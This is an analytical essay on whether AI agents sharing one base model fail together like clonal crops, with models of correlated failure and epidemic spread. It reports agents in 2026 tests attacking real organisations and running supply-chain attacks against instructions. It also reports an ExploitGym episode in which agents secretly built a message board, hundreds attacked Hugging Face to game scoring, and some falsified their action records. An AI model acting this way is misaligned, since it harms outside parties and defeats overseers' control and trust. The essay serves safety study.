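Continental Airlines' experience supports him on cost. Slammer disrupted the airline's operations in 2003, which gave it good reason to consider a mix of systems. Its director of information security told eWeek that the decision was ultimately an economic one, since each system would need its own specialist staff. Several of his counterparts at other companies agreed.

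Geer accepted that diversity is expensive but thought insecurity would cost more. He also had a different view of the Krebs cycle. The genes behind it are the most protected in living things, and he expected any infrastructure that works to be reduced to its essentials in the same way. Few people would say that Windows had been reduced to its essentials in 2004, or that large language models have been now.

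Aucsmith's airline example shows the limit of his argument more clearly. If a defect grounds the airline's only type of aircraft, the airline loses money, but passengers can fly with competitors that use another type. If every airline had bought the same aircraft, nobody could fly. Standardising may be right for each company and still leave the whole industry exposed, because a company that pays for a second system gets only part of the benefit. The same is true when companies choose a base model for their agents. Balint-Kurti and Pataky, defending the breeders, stress that seed companies also had good commercial reasons to adopt cms-T.

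### Two options or hundreds

South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of varieties of potato, and Schneier doubts that a choice between two operating systems gives anything like the same protection. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organisation used machines from ten suppliers who shared no code, any one flaw would put only about a tenth of the organisation at risk. But he thought it almost impossible to find more than three suitable operating systems, and so considered the whole debate "accurate but irrelevant".

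Ireland had dozens of potato varieties, and the blight ruined all those in common use. Schneier's essay repeats the popular story that the Irish planted only one variety. The real history supports his objection better, because it shows that different varieties can share a weakness, as three AI models also could.

He adds that a mixed network can be less secure than a uniform one, because an attacker can choose the weakest system in it. Suppose that any operating system has a 10 percent chance each year of a disastrous break-in, and that break-ins on different systems are independent. A company might run one system throughout or split its computers evenly between two:

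| | One system | Two systems, kept apart | Two systems, where a break-in spreads from one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any break-in | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| Chance of losing everything | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Average share of computers lost | 10% | 10% | 19% |

A bank that can't tolerate a single break-in would choose one system, while a country that needs some of its hospitals to stay open would choose two and keep them apart. Schneier is right about the first case, but the 2003 warning was about the second. Diverse software also makes more work for attackers, who have to put in effort for each target rather than once for all of them (Gearhart 2024).

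Some uniformity is unavoidable, since computers on the internet need common protocols to exchange data. Geer objected to everyone using the same program to carry out a protocol, not to sharing the protocol itself. His example was a specification so complicated that virtually the whole world relied on one piece of software to handle it. AI agents that work together likewise need a common message format, but they can run on different models.

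### One platform, varied automatically

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, have a better answer to the problem of too few options, which is to combine a monoculture with automated diversity. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they argue that this combination is a very sensible defence and that the usual view of software monocultures oversimplifies and misleads.

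The two men had set out this position in a report for the US Air Force, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). The Air Force planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and in October 2007 a workshop of specialists discussed whether this was safe. The report divides attacks into three kinds:

- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a computer. Uniformity helps here, because experts can check one setup carefully, while a network of many different setups will almost certainly contain a bad one.
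- **Technology attacks** exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because every machine has the same error.
- **Trust attacks** start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that other machines place in it. Diversity can make these easier, because the attacker has more kinds of machine to try first.

The best argument against the crop comparison is that a blight resembles a technology attack, but nothing in a potato field corresponds to a configuration attack. Anyone who reasons from crops will therefore see how uniformity does harm but miss how it protects. For example, an AI agent with needless access to its company's bank account has a configuration problem, which one well-tested standard setup would prevent.

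How much this matters depends on how common each kind of attack is. The workshop's participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, but they had no data to confirm this. They also expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone. The report therefore recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture but add automatic variation.

Memory layout randomisation is the main example. A program keeps its instructions and data at numbered addresses in a computer's memory. In a buffer overflow, a common attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has room for. The surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the instruction the program will carry out next. The attacker replaces that address with the address of code that takes over the machine. If every computer has the same layout, the same address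 works on all of them.

Windows Vista instead placed key areas of memory at random positions. Users noticed no difference, but an attack written for one computer would usually jump to the wrong address on another and crash the program. If there were 256 equally likely layouts (a number chosen for illustration) and a worm with a reproduction number of 10 had one guess per machine, that number would fall to about 0.04. eWeek expected the technique to block most of the buffer overflow tricks used in about two-thirds of worm attacks.

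The Schneider report acknowledges limits to this protection. The protection is only probabilistic, and researchers had already defeated some forms of automatic variation. The protection also turns a takeover into a crash, which is little help to an air force that needs its computers during a battle.

Geer called Microsoft's adoption of the technique "total vindication". He had a point, since Birman and Schneider accept that identical software is dangerous unless something varies. They disagree with the 2003 warning about whether the variation has to come from rival products. If it doesn't, Schneier's objections about cost and the small number of options are much weaker, because one supplier can produce thousands of variants cheaply.

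AI agents already vary automatically because their words are sampled at random, but this would protect them only if an attack depended on something that sampling changes. Memory randomisation works because it changes the exact detail an attacker needs to know, but sampling leaves a model's weights, and any flaw in them, unchanged.

### Attackers and repairs

The software developer Mike Gunderloy wrote in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* that "computers are not potatoes." He argued that the most widely used software wasn't always the worst hit. Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's rival web server, but worms had devastated Microsoft's and not Apache. He blamed Microsoft's shoddy programming and the number of people who disliked the company.

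Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, says popular software suffers more from attacks because it attracts more attackers and because each attempt to spread is more likely to reach a machine that runs it. Apache's better record suggests that software quality matters too, but it doesn't show that popularity is irrelevant.

Gunderloy also argued that people can repair software during an outbreak, while farmers with blighted potatoes can only eat something else. His example, Slammer, is a poor one because a patch had been available for six months before the outbreak. Farmers can also sometimes replace a vulnerable crop, as American growers had done with cms-T corn by 1972, although software can be repaired faster.

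According to Geer, Charney thought lessons from evolution might not apply to computers, because virus writers have intentions while organisms mutate without any. Geer answered that selection works the same way whether or not anyone intends the result, and that an intelligent attacker only speeds it up. If Geer is right, the comparison with crops understates the danger, because an attacker can deliberately search for a flaw that most machines share. But defenders can also search for the flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it.

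Geer then claimed that the lessons of nature apply to computing until somebody proves otherwise. This reverses the burden of proof. An analogy can suggest where to look for a danger, but whoever relies on it has to show that the two cases are alike in the relevant respect.

### Shared algorithms in hiring

Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan take roughly this view in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, where they warn against a quick comparison with agriculture. They examine the objections to shared algorithms one at a time, mostly as they apply to hiring, and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

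Hedden and Raghavan reject the best-known objection, that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An applicant the first firm passes over may be next on the list when the second firm hires. Sharing can change who goes without, and the ten might all belong to one social group. Whether sharing makes that more likely depends on how the available algorithms are biased, and Hedden and Raghavan find models that support either answer.

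Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers who raised the objection, is more concerned about algorithms that screen out applications before a person sees them. She thinks applicants whom every firm screens out this way never had a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that human attention is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

They also reject objections about people's control over their own prospects. A single algorithm might encourage applicants to game one score, but with several algorithms an applicant can still pick one firm and game its score. Using several algorithms also rewards people who send more applications, who tend to be richer.

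Hedden and Raghavan concede more to two objections about information. Several independent algorithms together provide more information about the applicants than one algorithm of the same quality. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with their own algorithms hired better people on average than firms that shared one. Hedden and Raghavan expect a smaller gap in practice, because real algorithms tend to make similar mistakes and a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals miss. They add that a single algorithm combining many could do at least as well, though it may not be practical to build.

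The objection they find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop people from discovering better options. Suppose a town has two restaurants, and the better one serves a few bad meals in its first week. If everyone follows one app that recommends the restaurant with the higher average rating, people stop going to the better one and its rating never recovers. If three groups use separate apps, each app may make the same mistake, but all three are less likely to. If each app has an independent 20 percent chance of error, all three go wrong 0.8 percent of the time.

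Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this result for choices repeated over a long enough period. They add that it may matter less in practice because large platforms deliberately show users some lower-rated options and some customers ignore recommendations.

Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that warned that a shared ranking can do harm. The new paper emphasises that the harm is modest and arises only under particular conditions, but it doesn't retract the earlier result.

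Neither paper is about attacks on AI agents. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later research, and acknowledge that their answer on exclusion depends on the number of places being fixed. Their counterexample is film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor, whereas two firms can't both hire the same person. Agents that pay invoices are more like the juries than the employers, because a forged invoice that fools one copy of a model can also fool the others.

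## Do copies of one model fail together as clones do?

A forged invoice that fools one copy of a model might fool all the others or only some of them. People who treat copies as clones expect nearly all of them to fail together, and the finance paper takes an extreme form of this view by assuming a failure correlation near one. Reid and colleagues claim only that agents on similar models have correlated vulnerabilities, which is a weaker claim because a vulnerable agent doesn't fail every time. Others, including Schneier in writing about computers, argue that surroundings and chance make even identical systems behave differently. The two sides disagree about how strongly failures are correlated, and that correlation can have any value from zero to one.

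### Average days and bad days

Suppose that N copies each have a chance p of failing on a given day. The correlation between the failures of any two copies is ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 if one copy's failure gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always fail on the same days. On average, a share p of the copies fails. The variance of that share, which measures how widely it swings around the average, is

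Var = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The formula adds the variance of each of the N copies, p(1 − p), to the covariance of each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, ρp(1 − p), and divides the total by N². The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the share.

With 1,000 copies and a failure rate of 5 percent, the results are:

| Correlation | Average number of failures | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Number of independent agents with the same swings |
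|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.7 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2.3 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 15.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 50 | 21.8 | 1 |

Uniformity changes the size of the worst day, not the average day. If no agents fail for nine days and 500 fail on the tenth, the average is still 50 a day. (That pattern has a correlation of about 0.47.)

Even a small correlation between failures matters in a large population. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of agents that fail is as unpredictable for a thousand agents as for ten independent ones. Adding more copies barely reduces this uncertainty when failures are correlated. With a million copies instead of a thousand, the standard deviation of the share that fail drops to 0.02 percentage points if they fail independently, but stays at 15.4 points if the correlation is 0.5.

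Copies that don't communicate make their random draws separately, so identical weights alone don't make their failures correlated. If a thousand copies handle a thousand unrelated invoices, knowing that one copy made a mistake barely helps predict whether another will make one that day. Their failures become correlated when many copies receive the same input and some inputs are more likely to cause failures than others.

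If a trigger reaches every copy on a fraction f of days and makes a share q of them fail, and nothing else ever goes wrong, the correlation is

ρ = q(1 − f)/(1 − fq)

For a rare trigger, the correlation between copies' failures is very close to q, the share of copies that the trigger causes to fail. A trigger that arrives one day in a hundred and causes 30 percent of the copies to fail gives a correlation of 0.30. A correlation near one therefore requires a trigger that reaches nearly every copy and causes nearly every copy it reaches to fail. How many copies a trigger reaches depends on how companies use their agents. Researchers can test how many of those copies would fail together by giving many copies the same input and counting how many do the same thing.

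### Fifty answers to the same question

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* comes close to such a test. In November 2025 its researchers gave 16 language models 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. In one version any valid answer would do, in another the answer had to match another player's, and in the third it had to differ. Each model answered each question 50 times in each version, with no memory of its earlier answers, for a total of 28,800 answers. The researchers also recruited 301 people, who each took part in one version.

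Their measure was the agreement rate, the chance that two answers picked at random are the same.

| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 4% |

The first row is the most relevant to failures, because the instructions did not push the answers together or apart. Copies agreed about four times as often as people did, but 42 percent of pairs gave different answers. An agreement rate of 58 percent implies that a model's most common answer made up, on average, between 58 and 77 percent of its replies.

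Models varied widely around the average. Gemma3-27B had an agreement rate of 92 percent, while DeepSeek-8B had a rate of 27 percent. Gemma's 50 replies to a question contained 1.4 different answers on average, compared with about 32 from 50 people. Gemma's copies still matched 93 percent of the time when they were told to give different answers.

Developers can adjust the randomness of a model's output with a setting called temperature. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten of the models at their lowest and highest temperatures. The lowest setting raised agreement in all three versions, while the highest lowered it, but not by a statistically significant amount. A company that turns the temperature down to make its agents predictable will therefore probably also make them more alike.

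The models could produce other answers. When the researchers told each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies agreed only 12 percent of the time.

These experiments measured similarity, not failure, since any city is a correct answer to a request for a city. Errors could be more or less concentrated than these answers. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. But copies were much more alike than people and, for most models, far from identical in what they did, so the results don't fit either extreme well.

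### The same model in repeated tests

Security tests on newer models provide evidence about actual misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models, partly by having agents try to break into practice networks. In July 2026 some of its agents attacked real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* records ten such runs out of 122, nine by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI later ran simulations to see how often OpenAI's models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates. Anthropic also simulated an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and ran the simulation on that model and two newer ones.

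| Model | Test | Share of runs with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | AISI, live internet | 21% (9 of 43) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, live internet | 3% (1 of 35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, simulation | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, simulation | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, simulation | none |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic, simulation | about 80% |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, simulation | about 30% |

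Nearly every model in the table misbehaved in some runs but not others. The models also differed greatly from one another, so the weights matter.

The 21 percent figure is the least reliable. AISI's runs used two practice networks, some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible within the rules, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Even if all 43 runs had been independent and alike, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. In the simulations, the models may have behaved differently because of signs that the situation wasn't real. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, so none of its rates can be taken as a forecast for agents in ordinary use.

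The clearest evidence that chance matters comes from a model that Anthropic uses internally. During one test, the model broke into other organisations' systems, then stopped once it concluded in its written reasoning that they were real. Anthropic restarted the model from points in that run, and in most of the reruns it carried on with the attack. Anthropic concedes that the model may have stopped by luck the first time. Each rerun had the same weights as the original run and the same history up to the restart point, but the outcomes differed.

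Copies can also make the same mistake. In four runs of one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic found these runs by searching its records for incidents, so they don't show how often the mistake occurs. They are still a good example of a common-cause failure, because the shared name misled copies that had no contact with each other.

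On some tasks, chance seems to make almost no difference to the result. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of AISI's hardest simulated network attack and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had given the models more access than AISI intended, and 12 successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. But if copies can succeed this consistently, some inputs may well make them fail just as consistently.

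Copies with shared weights have the same tendencies but don't always act the same way. A tendency can be as weak as 3 percent or close to certain, depending on the model and the input. The assumption of a correlation near one therefore looks too high as a general rule, but a much lower correlation still matters. A rare trigger that defeats 29 percent of copies gives a correlation of about 0.29, and at that level the share of a thousand agents that fail varies as much as it would among three or four independent agents.

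Variation between copies can even increase the risk when a single act is enough to do the damage. If each of ten copies independently has a 29.2 percent chance of launching an attack, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. If all ten always acted alike, the chance would be 29.2 percent. Farmers rarely face this problem with frost, because losing one plant matters little.

### Clones in different weather

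Cloned plants don't all fall ill together either. In Ireland, the blight destroyed far less of the crop in 1845, when it arrived late, than in 1846. Clones share a susceptibility, but how many become infected depends on weather and exposure.

Luck offers less protection when exposure is repeated. If each spore that lands has a 5 percent chance of starting an infection, a plant will probably escape the first few, but after 60 landings its chance of infection is 95 percent. In a badly blighted field, nearly every susceptible plant is eventually infected. Similarly, if a malicious message works on an agent 30 percent of the time, five independent attempts have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Random sampling therefore protects better against a one-off accident than against a persistent attacker.

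An agent's nearest equivalent to weather is its context, the instructions and earlier text that the model processes along with each new input. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely than the copy in the incident to interpret the evidence as coming from a real system. The incident copy's long history of work on the task seems to have changed how the same weights processed the same facts.

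AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports more than 600,000 tests on 23 models in 11 scenarios. AISI switched 12 features of the situation on and off independently and counted how often the models acted against the intentions of the people in the scenario. Giving a model an explicit goal changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5, as did implying that the people had a different aim. Telling a model not to do anything that humans would disapprove of also had one of the largest effects.

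A factor of 1.5 would separate an agent that misbehaves 20 percent of the time from one that misbehaves 30 percent of the time, and nobody would call either one safe. The factor is an average over many models and scenarios, however, and a well-chosen instruction may have a much larger effect in a particular case.

Fields in the same valley usually get the same weather, but two companies can give their agents quite different instructions. If both companies copy a popular template, those instructions will differ much less.

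### Different hybrids, one cytoplasm

Agents that share a base model but have different instructions are more like the corn hybrids of 1970 than like Lumper potatoes. The hybrids' varied nuclear genes could offer some protection against most diseases, but very little against race T, which exploited the cytoplasm the hybrids shared.

If the comparison holds, giving agents different instructions should protect them against some failures but do little about others. Anthropic's experiments appear to include examples of both. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 was far less responsive. With stronger signs that its surroundings were real, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm in its written reasoning, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The weakness in Opus 4.7 resembles a disease that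 the right nuclear genes can stop, while the one in Mythos 5 is closer to race T.

GPT-6 Astra falls somewhere between them. AISI rewrote Astra's instructions to state that only the listed local systems were part of the exercise, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated targets outside that list.

In the coordination experiments, researchers tried a milder kind of variety. They gave 14 of the models descriptions of 50 of the human participants, including age, occupation and education, and told each model to play on behalf of the person described. The models' answers became more like people's, but copies of a model were still much worse than people at giving different answers when they needed to. This is a fairly weak test of the corn comparison, because playing for a nurse rather than an accountant changes an agent less than giving it a new job and new tools.

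The comparison fails in at least three ways. One is that cytoplasm contains a small fraction of a plant's genes, while a base model determines most of an agent's behavior. Two agents built on the same model may therefore share many more weaknesses than two hybrids with the same cytoplasm did.

Instructions also depend on the model more than nuclear genes depended on the Texas cytoplasm. A gene for resistance to another disease worked in a cms-T plant as it did in any other, but an instruction works only if the model's weights turn it into the right behaviour, and those weights may contain the flaw the instruction is supposed to guard against. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

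Biologists traced the corn's susceptibility to one gene, and breeders could tell from a plant's maternal line whether it had the Texas cytoplasm. Anthropic, however, found no single cause when it searched the training data for the origin of Mythos 5's faulty reasoning. For now, developers mostly have to find such weaknesses by running the model and seeing what it does.

### A measurement that would settle it

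Worf and Arny separated the two influences in corn by planting pairs of inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm. An equivalent experiment on agents would use a few hundred realistic tasks with known right answers, including some designed to mislead. Researchers would collect the setups that a dozen companies use, run every setup on every task many times with one base model, and then repeat the runs with a second model. A hundred runs would measure a 30 percent failure rate to within about 9 points.

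The important comparison is between copies with identical setups and copies with different ones. If differently instructed copies fail on the same tasks almost as often as identical ones do, the comparison with corn holds and varying the instructions provides little protection. If their failures are no more correlated than those of agents on different models, the shared weights hardly matter. The answer probably varies by type of failure, so the experiment should report each type separately.

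AISI's study of environmental factors shows that testing on this scale is feasible. However, it reports how each factor changes the rate of misconduct, not how often two differently configured copies go wrong on the same input. Companies would also have to supply data on how often the same input reaches many of their agents at once, which no laboratory test can measure.

Such an experiment could still miss the most important failure, as Hooker's 1963 test of cms-T corn did because it didn't include race T. Anthropic's pre-release tests also gave no warning of the incidents. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. AISI considers it an urgent and open technical question how to find failures that no earlier model has shown. A low correlation in the experiment would be reassuring only about the kinds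 of trigger the researchers included.

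## Does anything spread among AI agents as a pathogen spreads?

A trigger that reaches every copy of a model can do great damage without anything passing between the copies. The crop epidemics worked differently, because each diseased plant helped to infect others. A pathogen does four things that make this possible:

- It reproduces on its host.
- It passes to new hosts.
- Its offspring differ slightly from one another.
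- The forms that infect the most hosts become more common, which is natural selection.

Text can spread among AI agents in a similar way. An agent that reads instructions can repeat them in an email, a file or a post. It often rewords them, so the copies vary, and the wordings that more agents repeat become more common. Malicious instructions, useful methods and habits such as how to label files could all spread this way. The text enters an agent's context but doesn't change the model's weights, so it disappears when the session ends unless the agent has saved it somewhere that another session will read.

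### Readers and followers

The reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that one case causes, has much the same form for agents as for potatoes:

R = (agents that read the message) × (chance that a reader both follows it and passes it on)

Suppose ten agents read a malicious message, each has a 20 percent chance of obeying it, and 60 percent of those that obey also pass it on. Then R = 10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the message can spread. If only 40 percent pass it on, R is 0.8 and the message dies out.

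Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, applied this kind of reasoning to agents that trade shares. Using published rates at which planted text takes control of an agent, they estimate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even with the leading model that best resisted such text in one test. With ten readers, R exceeds 1 only if each has more than a 10 percent chance of following the text and passing it on. A test that measures only whether agents obey the text would overstate R, since some will obey without passing anything on. Wang and Saxena also cite attacks in simulations and laboratory systems in which self-copying content reaches very large numbers of agents, but these are projections of what could happen in everyday use.

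The number of readers strongly affects how far a post spreads, and it is the biggest difference between a shared message board and neighbouring fields. Most spores from a diseased potato land on nearby plants, and those that land on a plant already infected cause no new case. A post can reach every agent that uses the board. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of following a post and passing it on, the average number of new cases per post, R, is 0.1 with ten readers and 10 with a thousand.

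Growth this rapid can't last, because the same agents read every round of posts. If ten of the thousand agents follow the first post and each writes another, all ten new posts go to the same thousand. R therefore describes only the first round or two. After that, the size of the outbreak depends on how many agents resist repeated exposure.

Posts also stay readable after the agents that wrote them have stopped, much as the Panama disease fungus stays in the soil after a banana plant dies. But a board is easier to control than a field in one respect, because its operator can shut it down and end all contact through it at once.

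### Mutation, contagion and recovery

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent have developed a fuller epidemic model. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, divide a collective failure into three processes. In mutation, an agent doing ordinary work starts to do something prohibited, without having copied another agent. In contagion, another agent receives the prohibited plan and carries it on. In recovery, an agent corrects itself or somebody stops it. ("Mutation" refers here to a change in what one session does, not a change in the weights.)

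If each decision has a chance p of starting such a failure, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in M decisions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

If each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a case, the probability of at least one case in 300,000 decisions is about 95 percent. A first case is therefore likely in a large population of agents, even if each agent is very reliable.

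What happens next depends on R. When all the agents run on one model, Wu and colleagues write it as

R = d × q

Here d is the average number of sessions that one affected session sends the plan to before it recovers or somebody stops it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the plan. If an affected session sends its plan to two others an hour for three hours, d is 6, and if q is 20 percent, R is 6 × 0.2, or 1.2. Stopping the session after two hours lowers R to 0.8. When R is below 1, outbreaks average 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first, so an R of 0.8 gives an average of five.

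The team tested one part of this model, whether agents that behave well on ordinary tasks will continue another agent's harmful work. They used a version of Qwen with weakened refusals to write records of harmful work that stopped just before the decisive action. They then gave each record to an AI model, presented it as that model's own earlier work, and told the model to continue. The 20 scenarios included refunds, software releases and medical privacy. A protected log recorded whether the model carried out the harmful action.

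| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

All four models did more harm when they inherited the work than when someone asked for it, although for Qwen the difference was a single scenario. Records written by Qwen also influenced the DeepSeek and GLM models, so a harmful plan may have a wider range of hosts than race T, which seriously damaged only corn with one type of cytoplasm.

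The team also cut the records short to see how much of the plan a model needed. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs in which the shortened record still ended with a complete action, and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek did no harm with any shortened record, but none of its runs completed the task safely; they timed out or ended unresolved. The GLM result suggests that an agent that passes on a vague summary of a plan may be much less infectious than one that passes on the next step ready to carry out. The researchers treat this part of the work as exploratory.

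No recipient had the chance to pass the plan to a third agent, so these percentages are not values of R. Each model tried each scenario once under each condition, so a score of 0 out of 20 on ordinary tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent. The harmful work was presented as the model's own, which may have made it more persuasive than a message from a stranger.

Wu and colleagues examined whether public software for testing agents let supposedly separate runs exchange information. One common default setup did, while another setup blocked the transfer. The researchers observed no outbreak. Because they gave the receiving side the sender's address, they showed that a path existed but did not show that an agent would find it.

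### The message board of July 2026

Agents found such a path at OpenAI in July 2026. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

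Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into test software through a specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but they all got software from one shared store, and on the evening of 8 July one of them turned part of that store into a message board.

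Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They did so mainly to find out how ExploitGym scored their work.

The timing is good evidence that the attack spread through the board. Early on 11 July, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were working on the attack. Then one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent joined. Without the board, each agent would have had to find its own way to extract the data.

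A participation rate of 90 percent could arise even if each message had only a small chance of recruiting its reader. If an agent read 50 posts about the attack (an invented number) and each independently had a 4.5 percent chance of persuading it, the agent would join 90 percent of the time. The board's early growth doesn't give a value for R either, because agents could find the board themselves while exploring the store, and OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

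Many agents joined because the attack seemed useful for their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring system, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or a share of divided work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't check the classifications closely. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

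Some agents held back. One saw signs of malicious activity and decided to stay out. Another kept using stolen access but decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a data set, and the agent that had proposed it complied. This resembles resistance in a crop, except that a resistant plant can't persuade its neighbour to resist. Such restraint was rare. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but the investigators documented only one outright refusal, and others may have stopped running before they had the chance to join. The investigators also found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

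The attack faded after about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

The account is limited because OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and because the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. The main events are better established than the agents' motives because the events also appear in the messages.

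### Copying and independent invention

The board also shows how practices varied and spread. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, a place on the board for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the board had become too cluttered. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent examined a mailbox created seven minutes earlier and wrote in its reasoning that it would use the new convention. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

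Another practice, signing messages with cryptographic keys, spread faster. Agents began doing this after one posted under another's name by mistake on 13 July, and it let readers check who had written a message. Nineteen agents posted keys within about two and a quarter hours. A later group of agents found the board and began signing too, so the practice outlasted its first users.

Something like selection also took place. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify the records of their own actions before the first method that caught on. That method came with code and instructions that others could use immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods may have failed to spread because their inventors hadn't shared them as conveniently, though errors in the reconstructed times are another possible explanation. Eventually at least 96 agents falsified some of their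 records, apparently in small tests.

Agents also abandoned methods deliberately. When one agent tried a risky experiment and stopped responding, others posted warnings not to repeat it. Agents could read about a failure, work out what had gone wrong and change the next attempt. A fungus can't learn from another fungus's failure, and harmful variants leave fewer offspring. The agents also improved their methods to reach a goal, whereas mutations arise without one.

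Identical agents can share an idea without passing it to one another. The agents put enormous effort into defeating a check they thought ExploitGym would make on how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI wasn't using that check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Some may have picked up the mistake on the board, but agents had also read the same paper about the benchmark and could have drawn the same conclusion separately. A plant with late blight must have caught the pathogen from somewhere, but a mistake shared by two agents is much weaker evidence that one got it from the other.

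### Were the agents copies of one model?

About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues call HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model", and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers were therefore a model monoculture, though not a perfectly uniform one. OpenAI withheld some details of HPIM's training, so readers can't tell from the published account how closely the two models are related.

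Uniformity may well have helped the messages spread. The agents often understood posts that seemed too short to make sense on their own. The investigators suggest that similar models working on similar tasks already shared much of the context. If so, sharing a model made an agent more likely to understand a post and act on it, which would raise R.

Sol's agents also seem to have joined less readily than the other model's. In a search for agents that had used the board, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts, about 10 percent, came from Sol. If Sol made up 5 percent of the attackers, its agents were roughly half as likely to take part. The comparison is rough because the percentages are rounded and the two groups may have run at different times or had different tasks.

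But the agents shared more than a model. They were working on the same benchmark and using the same software store, and many had impossible tasks. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. Any of these could explain much of what happened. The best test would be to repeat the episode with half the agents on an unrelated model, but OpenAI has deactivated HPIM and restricted researchers' access to it.

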